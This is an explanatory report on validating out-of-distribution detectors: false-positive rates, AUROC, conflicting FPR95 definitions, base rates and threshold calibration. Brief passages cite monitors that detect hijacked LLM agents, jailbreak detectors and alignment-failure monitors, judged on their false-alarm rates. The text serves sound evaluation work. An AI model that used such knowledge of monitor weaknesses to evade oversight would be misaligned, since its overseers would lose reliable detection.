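# Validating out-of-distribution detectors: the false-positive rate on in-distribution data

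## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it can be wrong

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not resemble the data a machine-learning model was trained on. The distribution is the source of the training examples, such as a population of patients photographed with certain cameras under certain lighting. Inputs from that source are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other source are OOD. A detector runs alongside the model and flags inputs that look OOD so that a person or a backup system can handle them.

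Most classifiers need an out-of-distribution detector because they have no way to decline to answer. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs must divide its output between "cat" and "dog", whatever the photograph shows. This design rests on what Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption, which is that nothing exists outside a fixed list of classes. If the network is given a photograph of an airplane, it may well return "dog" with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training only rewards the network for finding features that separate cats from dogs, and an airplane can have some of those features. Likewise, training a model to tell trucks from cars doesn't reward it for learning what distinguishes a dog from both.

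### Why the confidence is high

The last step in most classifiers is a function called softmax. The network computes one number per class, the logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each of them and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.51. Multiplying all three by ten raises that probability to 0.99, although the ratios between the logits are unchanged. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes much of classifiers' overconfidence to this fast-growing exponential. It reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% when given random noise.

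Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's top softmax probability approaches 1 as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, under a condition on the network's slopes given below. ReLU units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at its own constant rate. If no two classes have identical slopes in that region, the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the rest widens without limit, and softmax pushes the top probability towards 1.

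Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover images. Hein and colleagues tested the construction on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They scaled up noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images. The same network's average confidence was 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. An average of 0.800 is far too high for a network that was not trained on digits, but it is lower than 0.949, and a detector can use the difference.

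### Score, threshold, flag

A detector computes a number for each input, the OOD score, and compares it with a fixed threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector flags the input as OOD; otherwise it accepts the input as ID. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, follows this convention, in which a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD. Many papers use the opposite convention, and the formulas below reverse their scores where necessary. Many detectors are "post-hoc", which means they read the internal activations of an already trained classifier and return a score (Lee and Kang, 2026, *Dataset identity, not novelty*). The classifier doesn't need to be retrained.

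The simplest OOD score is 1 minus the classifier's top probability, which is called the maximum softmax probability. The logits 2, 1.5 and 1 score 0.49, and the logits 20, 15 and 10 score 0.01, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the first input and accept the second. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline, and it has been hard to replace. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still treats it as the standard baseline for predicting a classifier's errors, but shows how much information it discards. In one common image network, the classifier's final layer takes 768 features as input. Around any given input, the top probability responds, to a first approximation, to small changes along only one direction in that 768-dimensional space.

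A second family of scores looks at the features themselves. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the activations of the network's second-to-last layer as a vector *z*. From the training images they compute the mean vector μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread around those means in each direction. The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

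s(x) = the smallest value, over all classes, of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Because of the matrix Σ⁻¹, this score depends on an input's direction from the mean as well as its ordinary distance. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation. An input five units from the mean scores an unremarkable 1 along the first direction but 25 along the second. The newer Mahalanobis++ score, which Lee and Kang compare against, first rescales every feature vector to length one.

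### The four outcomes

An input is either ID or OOD, and the detector either flags it or accepts it. Suppose an evaluator runs a detector on 1,000 ID images and 200 OOD images and gets these counts:

| | Flagged as OOD | Accepted as ID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 50 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 1,000 |
| OOD inputs | 160 (true positives) | 40 (misses) | 200 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. A miss lets the model's unfounded answer through, and a false positive sends an ordinary input to a person for review. Balachandran (2026) argues in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector whose FPR silently doubles is not usable in production.

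Papers differ on what they call a "positive". In the table, a positive is a flag, so a false positive is an ID input that the detector flags as OOD. Zhang and colleagues use the word in the same way. Lee and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so their false positive is an OOD input that the detector fails to flag. On the counts above, the same detector on the same images has an FPR of 5% under the first definition and 20% under the second. The benchmark metric FPR95 has two opposite definitions for the same reason. From here on, this report uses the first definition, even when it discusses a source that uses the second.

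The FPR and the detection rate both depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the detector flag more ID and OOD inputs, so both rates rise. A higher threshold reduces both rates. It might flag only 10 of the 1,000 ID images and 110 of the 200 OOD images, for an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 55%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from 0% on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because the detector catches many OOD inputs while flagging few ID ones.

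AUROC is the area under that curve. It is also the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, so calculating it doesn't require a threshold. If three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.5 and 0.9, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Swapping the positive class doesn't change AUROC, provided the direction of the score is also reversed.

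### How the two scores go wrong

Because AUROC only compares inputs with each other, a classifier can be badly overconfident and still yield a decent detector. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, the digit classifier that gave noise 91% confidence reached an AUROC of 90% against that noise, since real digits got even higher confidence. Confidence can also separate the two kinds of input poorly. In the same study, a network trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech reached an AUROC of only 61% at telling newspaper text from weblogs, which are fairly close to it in style.

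Mahalanobis distance did better in its first test. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, used images of house numbers as OOD data, and set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. Maximum softmax probability detected 32% of the house numbers, while the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Making a small adjustment to each input and using a weighted combination of scores from several layers raised the Mahalanobis figure to 96%.

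Li and colleagues' core objection is that neither score measures whether an image is OOD. Softmax confidence reflects how strongly the classifier favors one label, and an ordinary ID image may fit several. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from more than one class. These images come from the training distribution but draw low confidence, and the scores that Li and colleagues tried separated them from real OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Any threshold strict enough to catch the OOD images will also flag many of these, so these false positives are not due to bad luck or a badly chosen threshold.

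Feature distance can also fail when the network hasn't learned the features that separate OOD inputs from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two groups overlapped in feature space, and the Mahalanobis score got an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a network that classified photographs of skin lesions, using OOD images with ink marks on the skin. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. They attribute this to Σ⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions in which the training features already vary a lot, because changes of colour tend to lie along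 those directions.

A detector can make both kinds of error even on an easy task. Valdenegro-Toro trained a digit classifier and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The AUROC was 0.97, but the classifier was still highly uncertain on some malformed but real digits and confidently classified some clothes as digits.

### Two kinds of shift

The examples so far mix two ways in which an input can differ from the training data. Under semantic shift, the input shows a kind of object that was not in the training set, such as an apple or a mountain given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, so none of the available labels is correct. Under covariate shift, the kind of object is familiar but the conditions are new, so a correct label exists, although the network may not predict it. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) lists weather, illumination and sensor noise as typical causes,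 and Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs and then shown drawings of them.

Researchers agree that a detector should flag semantic shift but disagree about covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID because it is still a dog and a good classifier should recognise it. Anthony and colleagues count a lesion photograph with ink on it as OOD, even though the lesion belongs to a known class. Both are defensible, but whether flagging the blurry dog is a correct detection or a false positive depends on which choice the evaluator makes. An FPR therefore can't be interpreted until the evaluator has said which inputs count as ID.

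### Training, calibration and test data

Building and validating a detector requires three separate sets of ID data. Training data is used to fit the classifier and, for the Mahalanobis score, to compute the class means and covariance. Calibration data is held out and used only to set the threshold. To allow a 5% FPR, an evaluator scores the calibration inputs and sets the threshold near the value that 5% of the scores exceed. The evaluator then measures the FPR on test data that was not used in either step, and measures the detection rate on OOD inputs.

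Setting the threshold on the training examples saves data, but it tends to raise the false-positive rate (FPR) on new in-distribution inputs. The detector was fitted to the training examples, so new inputs tend to lie further from the class means, and more of them cross the threshold. Balachandran aimed for an FPR of 10% with thresholds from training data and got 19.4%. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) follows the standard practice of fitting detectors on training data and taking thresholds from held-out scores.

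A threshold set for a 5% FPR achieves that rate, on average, only if new inputs behave like the calibration inputs. People skip the third job because the 5% seems guaranteed. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) is a more careful example from particle physics. It concerns detectors that look for faulty stretches of recording from the ATLAS experiment at CERN. The threshold is set on clean reference recordings, using a ranking rule from conformal prediction, with a target FPR of 1%. The recordings date from weeks apart, and conditions may have changed in between, so the study treats the 1% as an assumption and measures the FPR again on separate clean recordings.

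Benchmarks divide their data for somewhat different purposes. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues keep the 50,000 official training images for training and split the 10,000 official test images into 1,000 validation images, used to choose a detector's settings, and 9,000 test images. Anyone deploying the detector still needs in-distribution images to set the threshold, and more to check it.

In-distribution (ID) inputs are easier to collect than out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because the developer already has some or can get more, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a deployed model might meet. Yet a developer could run a detector on 200 OOD images, see it flag 160 of them, and stop there. This would complete the bottom row of the table but leave the top row empty. Without knowing how often the detector flags fresh ID inputs, the developer can't tell whether it distinguishes OOD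 inputs from ID ones.

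## What a detection rate proves when false positives are not measured

A detector that flags 160 of 200 OOD images has a measured detection rate of 80%. A program that flags every input would score 100% on the same test, and one that flags 80% of inputs at random would score about 80%. The detector's score therefore doesn't show that it can distinguish OOD images from in-distribution ones, because the test included no in-distribution images.

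A low detection rate is informative even without a false-positive rate. If a detector flags 20% of a set of OOD images, it misses the other 80% at that threshold, regardless of how many ID inputs it flags. A high detection rate proves much less, since any detector can flag most OOD images if its threshold is low enough.

The same gap appears in the mathematics. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, give two standard ways to state the goal of OOD detection. One is to maximise the detection rate while keeping the FPR below a limit α. The other is to minimise a total cost:

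c₁ × FPR + c₂ × (1 − detection rate)

Here c₁ is the penalty for false positives and c₂ is the penalty for misses. If the evaluator drops the limit α or sets c₁ to zero, flagging every input becomes an optimal strategy.

### The evidence in one flag

Suppose that 10 OOD inputs and 990 ID inputs arrive at a detector with a detection rate of 80% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 8 of the OOD inputs and, on average, 49.5 of the ID inputs. The odds that an input is OOD were 10 to 990 before the flag and are 8 to 49.5 after it, which is 16 times higher. That factor is 80% divided by 5%, and the rule holds for any mixture of inputs:

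odds after a flag = odds before it × (detection rate / FPR)

Statisticians call the fraction a likelihood ratio, and it measures how much evidence one flag provides. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, a commentary on medical testing, calls a test with a ratio of 1 useless, because it comes back positive as often in healthy people as in sick ones. If the ratio is below 1, a positive result is evidence that the person is healthy.

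With a detection rate of 95%, the likelihood ratio is 950 if the FPR is 0.1%, 19 if it is 5%, and 1 if it is 95%. The ratio has no upper limit, but it can't fall below 0.95 because the FPR can't exceed 100%. If a developer reports 95% detection but doesn't report the FPR, readers can't tell whether a flag is nearly conclusive evidence that the input is OOD or slight evidence that it is ID.

The inputs that the detector accepts are just as hard to interpret, because a 95% detection rate alone does not show that they are safe. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an input is OOD by (1 − detection rate) / (1 − FPR). At a 5% FPR this factor is 0.05/0.95, a 19-fold reduction. At a 95% FPR it is 0.05/0.05, so an accepted input is as likely to be OOD as an untested one.

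### Two meanings of "control"

Statisticians control an error rate by keeping it below a chosen target, such as an FPR of 5%. "Control" means something different in the laboratory, where a negative control is a case in which the experiment should find nothing. Scientists include one to check that the procedure doesn't produce positive results by itself.

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film. The researchers left some samples untreated, where the film should grow normally, and treated others with an antibiotic known to prevent it. If either control had behaved unexpectedly, the results for the new compounds might have been unreliable. The paper also discusses a brain-stimulation study in which some participants who received no stimulation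 still showed a significant change in response accuracy, so any similar change in the stimulated participants called for caution.

A test of an OOD detector needs held-out ID images as a control, because without them a programming mistake can look like success. Suppose the script that loads the test images swaps their red and blue channels. Every image now differs from the training data, so the detector may flag nearly all the OOD images. The detector would also flag ordinary ID images loaded by the same script, which would reveal the mistake.

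*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) includes a negative control in its test of detectors that monitor a simulated moon lander. Some detectors add up small deviations over time, so their scores can climb late in a flight even if nothing is wrong. The benchmark therefore compares scores after a fault with scores from fault-free flights at the same time steps. Several detectors still identified corrupted observations accurately, but delayed observations remained hard to detect.

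Held-out ID data are used for both error control (the calibration set) and the negative control (the ID test set). With a 5% target FPR, a detector is expected to flag about 50 of 1,000 inputs in the negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper on causal research, recommends deciding in advance what will count as a null result. For a detector, this would be the target rate with an allowance for sampling error. Running the detector on the ID test set matters because a threshold can miss its target, as Balachandran's did when a 10% target gave an FPR of 19.4%.

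### When OOD inputs are rare

The practical effect of a 5% FPR depends on what fraction of the incoming inputs are OOD. If 0.1% of a million inputs are OOD, then 1,000 are OOD and 999,000 are ID. A detector with a 95% detection rate flags 950 of the OOD inputs. The table shows how many ID inputs the detector also flags at four different FPRs.

| FPR | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Share of flags that are OOD |
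|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 950 | 499,500 | 0.19% |
| 95% | 950 | 949,050 | 0.1% |

The detection rate is 95% in every row. At a 5% FPR, a reviewer must look through more than 50 flagged inputs, on average, to find one that is OOD. At a 0.1% FPR, almost half of the flagged inputs are OOD. In the last row, the flagged inputs contain the same share of OOD inputs as the whole million, so the flags don't help the reviewer find them.

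The table also shows that a small reduction in the FPR would prevent more errors than perfect detection. Lowering the FPR from 5% to 4% would remove 9,990 false alarms, while raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would catch another 50 OOD inputs.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that watches computer networks for intruders. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits it and finds that the field still does not clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate must be. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply the same arithmetic to error rates they measured. Their detectors look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email. One had an AUROC of almost 0.88, yet it would raise about twelve false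 alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks.

Developers seldom know in advance what share of inputs will be OOD, and the 0.1% above is only an illustration. They can still measure the FPR, which requires only ID inputs, and then calculate the number of false alarms for several plausible shares. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false positives in relation to the base rate so that readers can judge the workload.

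### Why false positives are likely

A detector that is good at catching OOD inputs may also flag many ID ones. Li and colleagues' objection to feature-based and confidence-based scores suggests this, since an ordinary ID input can have unusual features, an ambiguous label, or both.

Models that estimate how common an input is in the training data can also score some ID inputs as much more OOD-like than others. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If it contains as many dogs as cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learned the frequency of every breed would score a typical dog as 100 times more OOD-like than a typical cat, although both are ID.

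To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images. The ID images came from ImageNet, and the hardest OOD set, ImageNet-OOD, contains photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On that set, the oracle's AUROC was below 95% even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call the remaining gap to 100% irreducible. That is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better, but real detectors don't have the OOD examples that the oracle was trained on.

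A detector with an AUROC of 95% can still produce many false positives. Suppose its ID and OOD scores follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs then flags about 25% of ID inputs. Raising the threshold until the FPR is 0.1% cuts the detection rate to about 22%. Real scores needn't follow bell curves, but the calculation shows how far the table's best row is from what people usually expect from an AUROC of 95%.

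In a second experiment, Li and colleagues measured how much the Mahalanobis score loses by using every feature. They combined the features of ID and OOD images, found the directions in which they varied most, and kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average over four networks. The gain didn't extend to other OOD data. For one network, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it considerably worse on photographs of textures and of plants and animals. Developers therefore can't choose directions this way unless they know which OOD inputs the detector will receive.

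Paplhám and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion. They show that, at any FPR, no OOD score gives a higher detection rate than an input's probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. A detector fitted only to ID data can estimate the ID density but not the OOD density. They also ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 images by how well each located the classifier's avoidable errors and by how well it detected OOD images. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. A good measure of the classifier's own shortcomings may therefore be a poor OOD detector.

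Li and colleagues also report the detection rates of common detectors at a fixed FPR. With thresholds set to flag 5% of ID images, maximum softmax probability missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD sets. Its detection rate was therefore 33.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.7, compared with 19 for 95% detection at the same FPR. To detect 95% of OOD images, these detectors would need much looser thresholds, which would raise their FPRs above 5%. If someone reports 95% detection on similar data without reporting the FPR, a high FPR is a likely explanation.

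### AUROC as a substitute

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a developer might report it instead of an FPR. It exposes a detector that flags everything, because giving every input the same score produces an AUROC of 50%. But calculating AUROC requires scores for ID inputs, so anyone who has calculated it can also estimate an FPR by choosing a threshold.

AUROC measures only how well a detector's scores rank OOD inputs above ID inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that even a perfect AUROC only means that some threshold separates the two test sets without error. The developer still has to find that threshold, and a slightly different one may perform badly. They also simulated three detectors, each with an AUROC of 84.7%. At thresholds that caught 95% of OOD inputs, the detectors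 flagged 46%, 61% and 63% of ID inputs.

Benchmarks often choose a new threshold for every OOD test set, but a deployed detector needs one threshold for all inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing it with ID data, or with OOD data kept out of the final test, and reporting both error rates at that threshold. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* suggests calculating the area under the ROC curve only where the FPR is low enough to be practical. This matters most when the acceptable FPR is very low. Under the bell-curve assumption, catching 95% of OOD inputs at a 0.1% FPR requires an AUROC of about 99.96%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that AUROC doesn't indicate how well detectors of jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a language model's safeguards) protect users at low FPRs.

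### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A missed OOD input may do far more harm than a false alarm. If a classifier misreads a scan from an unfamiliar machine, a patient may go untreated, while a false alarm might take a radiologist a few minutes to check. This can justify a low threshold for flagging inputs and a high FPR. The developer still needs to know the FPR, because the best threshold depends on how many more false alarms come with each additional OOD input detected.

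Medical researchers make this trade-off explicit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would agree to a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that a missed cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, since 80% divided by 20% is 4. If *r* stands for this ratio of harms, the value of a test is proportional to:

true positives − false positives / r

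*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares this value with the value of treating every patient and the value of treating none. A classifier is worth using only if it beats both. The equivalents for an OOD detector are flagging every input and flagging none.

In the million-input example with a 5% FPR, the detector beats flagging nothing if a miss is at least 53 times as harmful as a false alarm. It beats flagging everything if a miss is less than about 19,000 times as harmful. Above that ratio, the 50 OOD inputs it misses outweigh the 949,050 false alarms it avoids. With a 50% FPR, the detector beats both alternatives only if a miss is between about 526 and 9,990 times as harmful. At 95%, both limits are 999, so the detector can't beat both alternatives at any ratio. Even if a developer knows that a miss is 1,000 times worse than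 a false alarm, this doesn't show that the detector is worth running unless the FPR is also known.

The calculation also assumes that catching an OOD input prevents harm, which isn't always true. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili inputs, which really were unlike its training data.

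### Flags that only order a queue

Some teams use OOD scores only to decide what to review first. A team might read only the 1,000 highest-scoring inputs out of every million. It then doesn't need a threshold or a target FPR, and false positives can't create more work than planned. They can if someone must read every flagged input, whatever the order. The agent monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested would send about a fifth of all sessions to an analyst when 2% were attacks.

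Even when the number of places is fixed, ID inputs take up some that could go to OOD inputs. Suppose again that 1,000 of the million inputs are OOD, that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the AUROC is 95%. About 200 of the 1,000 places then go to OOD inputs and 800 to ID inputs, so the team misses the other 800 OOD inputs. This is still about 200 times as many OOD inputs as a random choice would find, and it may be all the team needs.

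To predict such a result, the team must know how often in-distribution (ID) inputs receive extremely high scores. The relevant inputs are roughly the top 0.1% by score, so a test set of 1,000 ID images would contain about one.

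## How published metrics report or hide false positives

Most papers on OOD detection report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no paper that left out AUROC, and most of the work they reviewed also reported a metric at a fixed threshold, usually FPR95. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, so its meaning depends on which class a paper calls positive.

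### Two metrics called FPR95

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presented ODIN, a detector that divides a classifier's logits by a large constant and changes each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence before scoring it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with OOD images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the abstract reports that ODIN lowered the "false positive rate" from 34.7% with maximum softmax probability to 4.3%.

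Liang and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so their false positives are OOD images that the detector missed. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, maximum softmax probability missed 34.7% of the OOD images and ODIN missed 4.3%. ODIN did not reduce false alarms, because the threshold fixed the share of ID images flagged at 5% for both detectors.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports the effect of also training the network on a large, varied collection of outlier images. It treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the probability that an ID input raises a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this false-alarm rate fell from 34.9% with maximum softmax probability alone to 9.5% after the extra training, averaged over several OOD sets.

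The two baselines, 34.7% and 34.9%, come from the same score on the same ID dataset, but they measure different errors, so their closeness doesn't show a successful replication. The first is the share of OOD inputs missed by a detector with an FPR of 5% and a detection rate of 65.3%. The second is the FPR of a detector with a detection rate of 95%. A flag from the first detector multiplies the odds that an input is OOD by 13, compared with less than 3 for the second.

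Researchers have sometimes changed which class they treat as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues place Hendrycks's earlier paper with Gimpel and the 2022 edition of the OpenOOD benchmark in the group that treats ID data as positive. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD instead counts ID images flagged as OOD as false positives.

Both definitions are still in use. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which presents 655 OOD images found in ImageNet's validation set, counts OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) also takes its metrics from Liang and colleagues. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead defines FPR95 as the rate at which the detector mistakes ID samples for OOD ones.

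In their moon-lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues introduce FPR95 as a commonly reported metric and cite Liang and colleagues as the first reference, but they calculate a different quantity. Theirs is the share of fault-free scores that would trigger an alarm at a threshold that catches 95% of the faulty ones. They state this definition, so their own results are clear. However, a reader who compared them with Liang and colleagues' results would be comparing false alarms in the benchmark with misses in the earlier paper.

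Other definitions don't say whether ID or OOD is the positive class. *Hypergraph Neural Stochastic Diffusion* (2026) describes FPR95 as the extent to which the method mistakes "negative" samples for "positive" ones. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026), on a medical classifier for DNA data, lists the metric without naming the positive class. It also sets a standard for a strong detector, a true-negative rate of at least 90% at a 95% true-positive rate. If ID is positive, a detector that just meets this standard flags 50 of every 1,000 ID samples and misses 10% of OOD samples. If OOD is positive, it flags 100 of every 1,000 ID samples and misses 5% of OOD samples. When a paper doesn't name the positive class, the surest way to find out is to check which inputs its code labels 1.

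### A worked example

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for OOD inputs. A random OOD score minus a random ID score then has mean 3 and standard deviation √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. This difference is positive 91% of the time, so the AUROC is 91%.

| Threshold | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | FPR95 in the paper |
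|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645, which accepts 95% of ID inputs | 5% | 75% | 25% (ID-positive) |
| −0.29, which catches 95% of OOD inputs | 61% | 95% | 61% (OOD-positive) |

The detector and the data are the same in both rows. Readers of a published table have to work backwards from the last column. An ID-positive FPR95 of 25% means an FPR of 5% and a detection rate of 75%. An OOD-positive FPR95 of 61% means an FPR of 61% and a detection rate of 95%. Some papers instead print the true-negative rate, which is 100% minus the FPR95. The 95 can also change, as when Hendrycks and colleagues use a detection rate of 90% for their text classifiers and label the column FPR90.

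The choice of definition can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second detector has the two spreads exchanged, so that ID scores have a standard deviation of 2 and OOD scores a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC is still 91%, but its ID-positive FPR95 is 61% and its OOD-positive FPR95 is 25%, so each detector beats the other under one definition. The same happened among the three equal-AUROC detectors that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated. The detector that flagged the fewest ID inputs while catching 95% of OOD inputs missed the most OOD inputs when only 5% of ID inputs could be flagged. It missed 80%, compared with 46% and 54% for the other two.

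A column headed "detection error" can help reveal ID false positives, although this term too has two meanings. Liang and colleagues average the error rates on ID and OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so their figure is always 2.5% plus half the FPR95. ODIN detected every image of pure noise, and its detection error was still 2.5%, half of the fixed 5% of ID images rejected. This 2.5% is the only trace of ID false positives in their main results.

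*Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness* instead defines detection error as the lowest average of the two error rates that any threshold achieves. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues seem to do the same. For one CIFAR-10 network they report an FPR95 of 30.5% and a detection error of 8.8%. The formula of Liang and colleagues would give 17.75%. If 8.8% is the lowest average, the two error rates at that threshold add up to 17.6%, so the FPR there is at most 17.6%.

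### An FPR of 5% that nobody measured

To calculate the ID-positive FPR95 with 1,000 ID test images, an evaluator scores the images and sets the threshold so that 50 scores lie above it. The evaluator then scores the OOD images and counts how many fall below the threshold. The evaluator doesn't need to count the flagged ID images, because the threshold was chosen to flag 50 of them.

The FPR would be 5% for any detector, including one that scored images at random. It would still be 5% with the loading mistake described earlier, in which a script swaps the red and blue channels. The ID test images would differ from the network's training data and get high scores, but the threshold would rise with them, and 50 images would still lie above it. ID test images work as a negative control only if the evaluator fixes the threshold before scoring them.

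Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show the effect by comparing two detectors, ODIN and SNGP. When they set the threshold from the ID scores, the FPR was 5.00% for both detectors on every OOD set. Only the miss rate varied, and for ODIN it ranged from 4.3% on TinyImageNet to 50.9% on house numbers. They then set the threshold so that each detector made both kinds of error equally often on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 other classes of small photographs. The FPR was then 19.56% for ODIN and 16.22% for SNGP. Neither figure was fixed in advance, although the ID scores still helped determine the threshold.

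Fixing the FPR is a sensible way to compare detectors. Statisticians compare tests the same way, and the ID-positive FPR95 is one minus a test's power at the 5% level. If the test images are a random sample of the ID inputs the detector will receive, the same threshold should also flag about 5% of new ID inputs, with a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points for 9,000 test images and 0.7 for 1,000. This calculation assumes that the new inputs come from the same source and can't be used to check it, so a hospital could install the detector and find that it flags 20% of ordinary scans without contradicting the published table.

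### A threshold that needs OOD data

The OOD-positive FPR95 measures how often a detector flags ID inputs. Its weakness is that the evaluator sets the threshold using the scores of the OOD test set. A different OOD set therefore gives a different threshold and a different FPR, even when the ID data stay the same.

For example, Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM, a detector that predicts the lander's next position and speed and scores the error in its prediction. They introduced a fault that exaggerates every movement of the lander by an adjustable amount. As they raised the fault's severity from 0.1 to 0.8, the FPR95 fell from 69.5% to 17.0%, because larger faults produced higher scores and a higher threshold was enough to catch 95% of them. At any fixed threshold, PEDM was no less likely to raise an alarm on a fault-free flight.

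FPR95 also depends on the choice of OOD data in image benchmarks. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, list the OOD-positive FPR95 of 18 detectors on OpenOOD. For maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, it is 53.6% with OOD images that resemble the training data and 31.4% with images that don't. Each figure is the share of in-distribution images flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of one particular OOD collection. Someone about to deploy the detector doesn't have a sample of the OOD inputs it will receive, so they can't find the threshold that either figure refers to.

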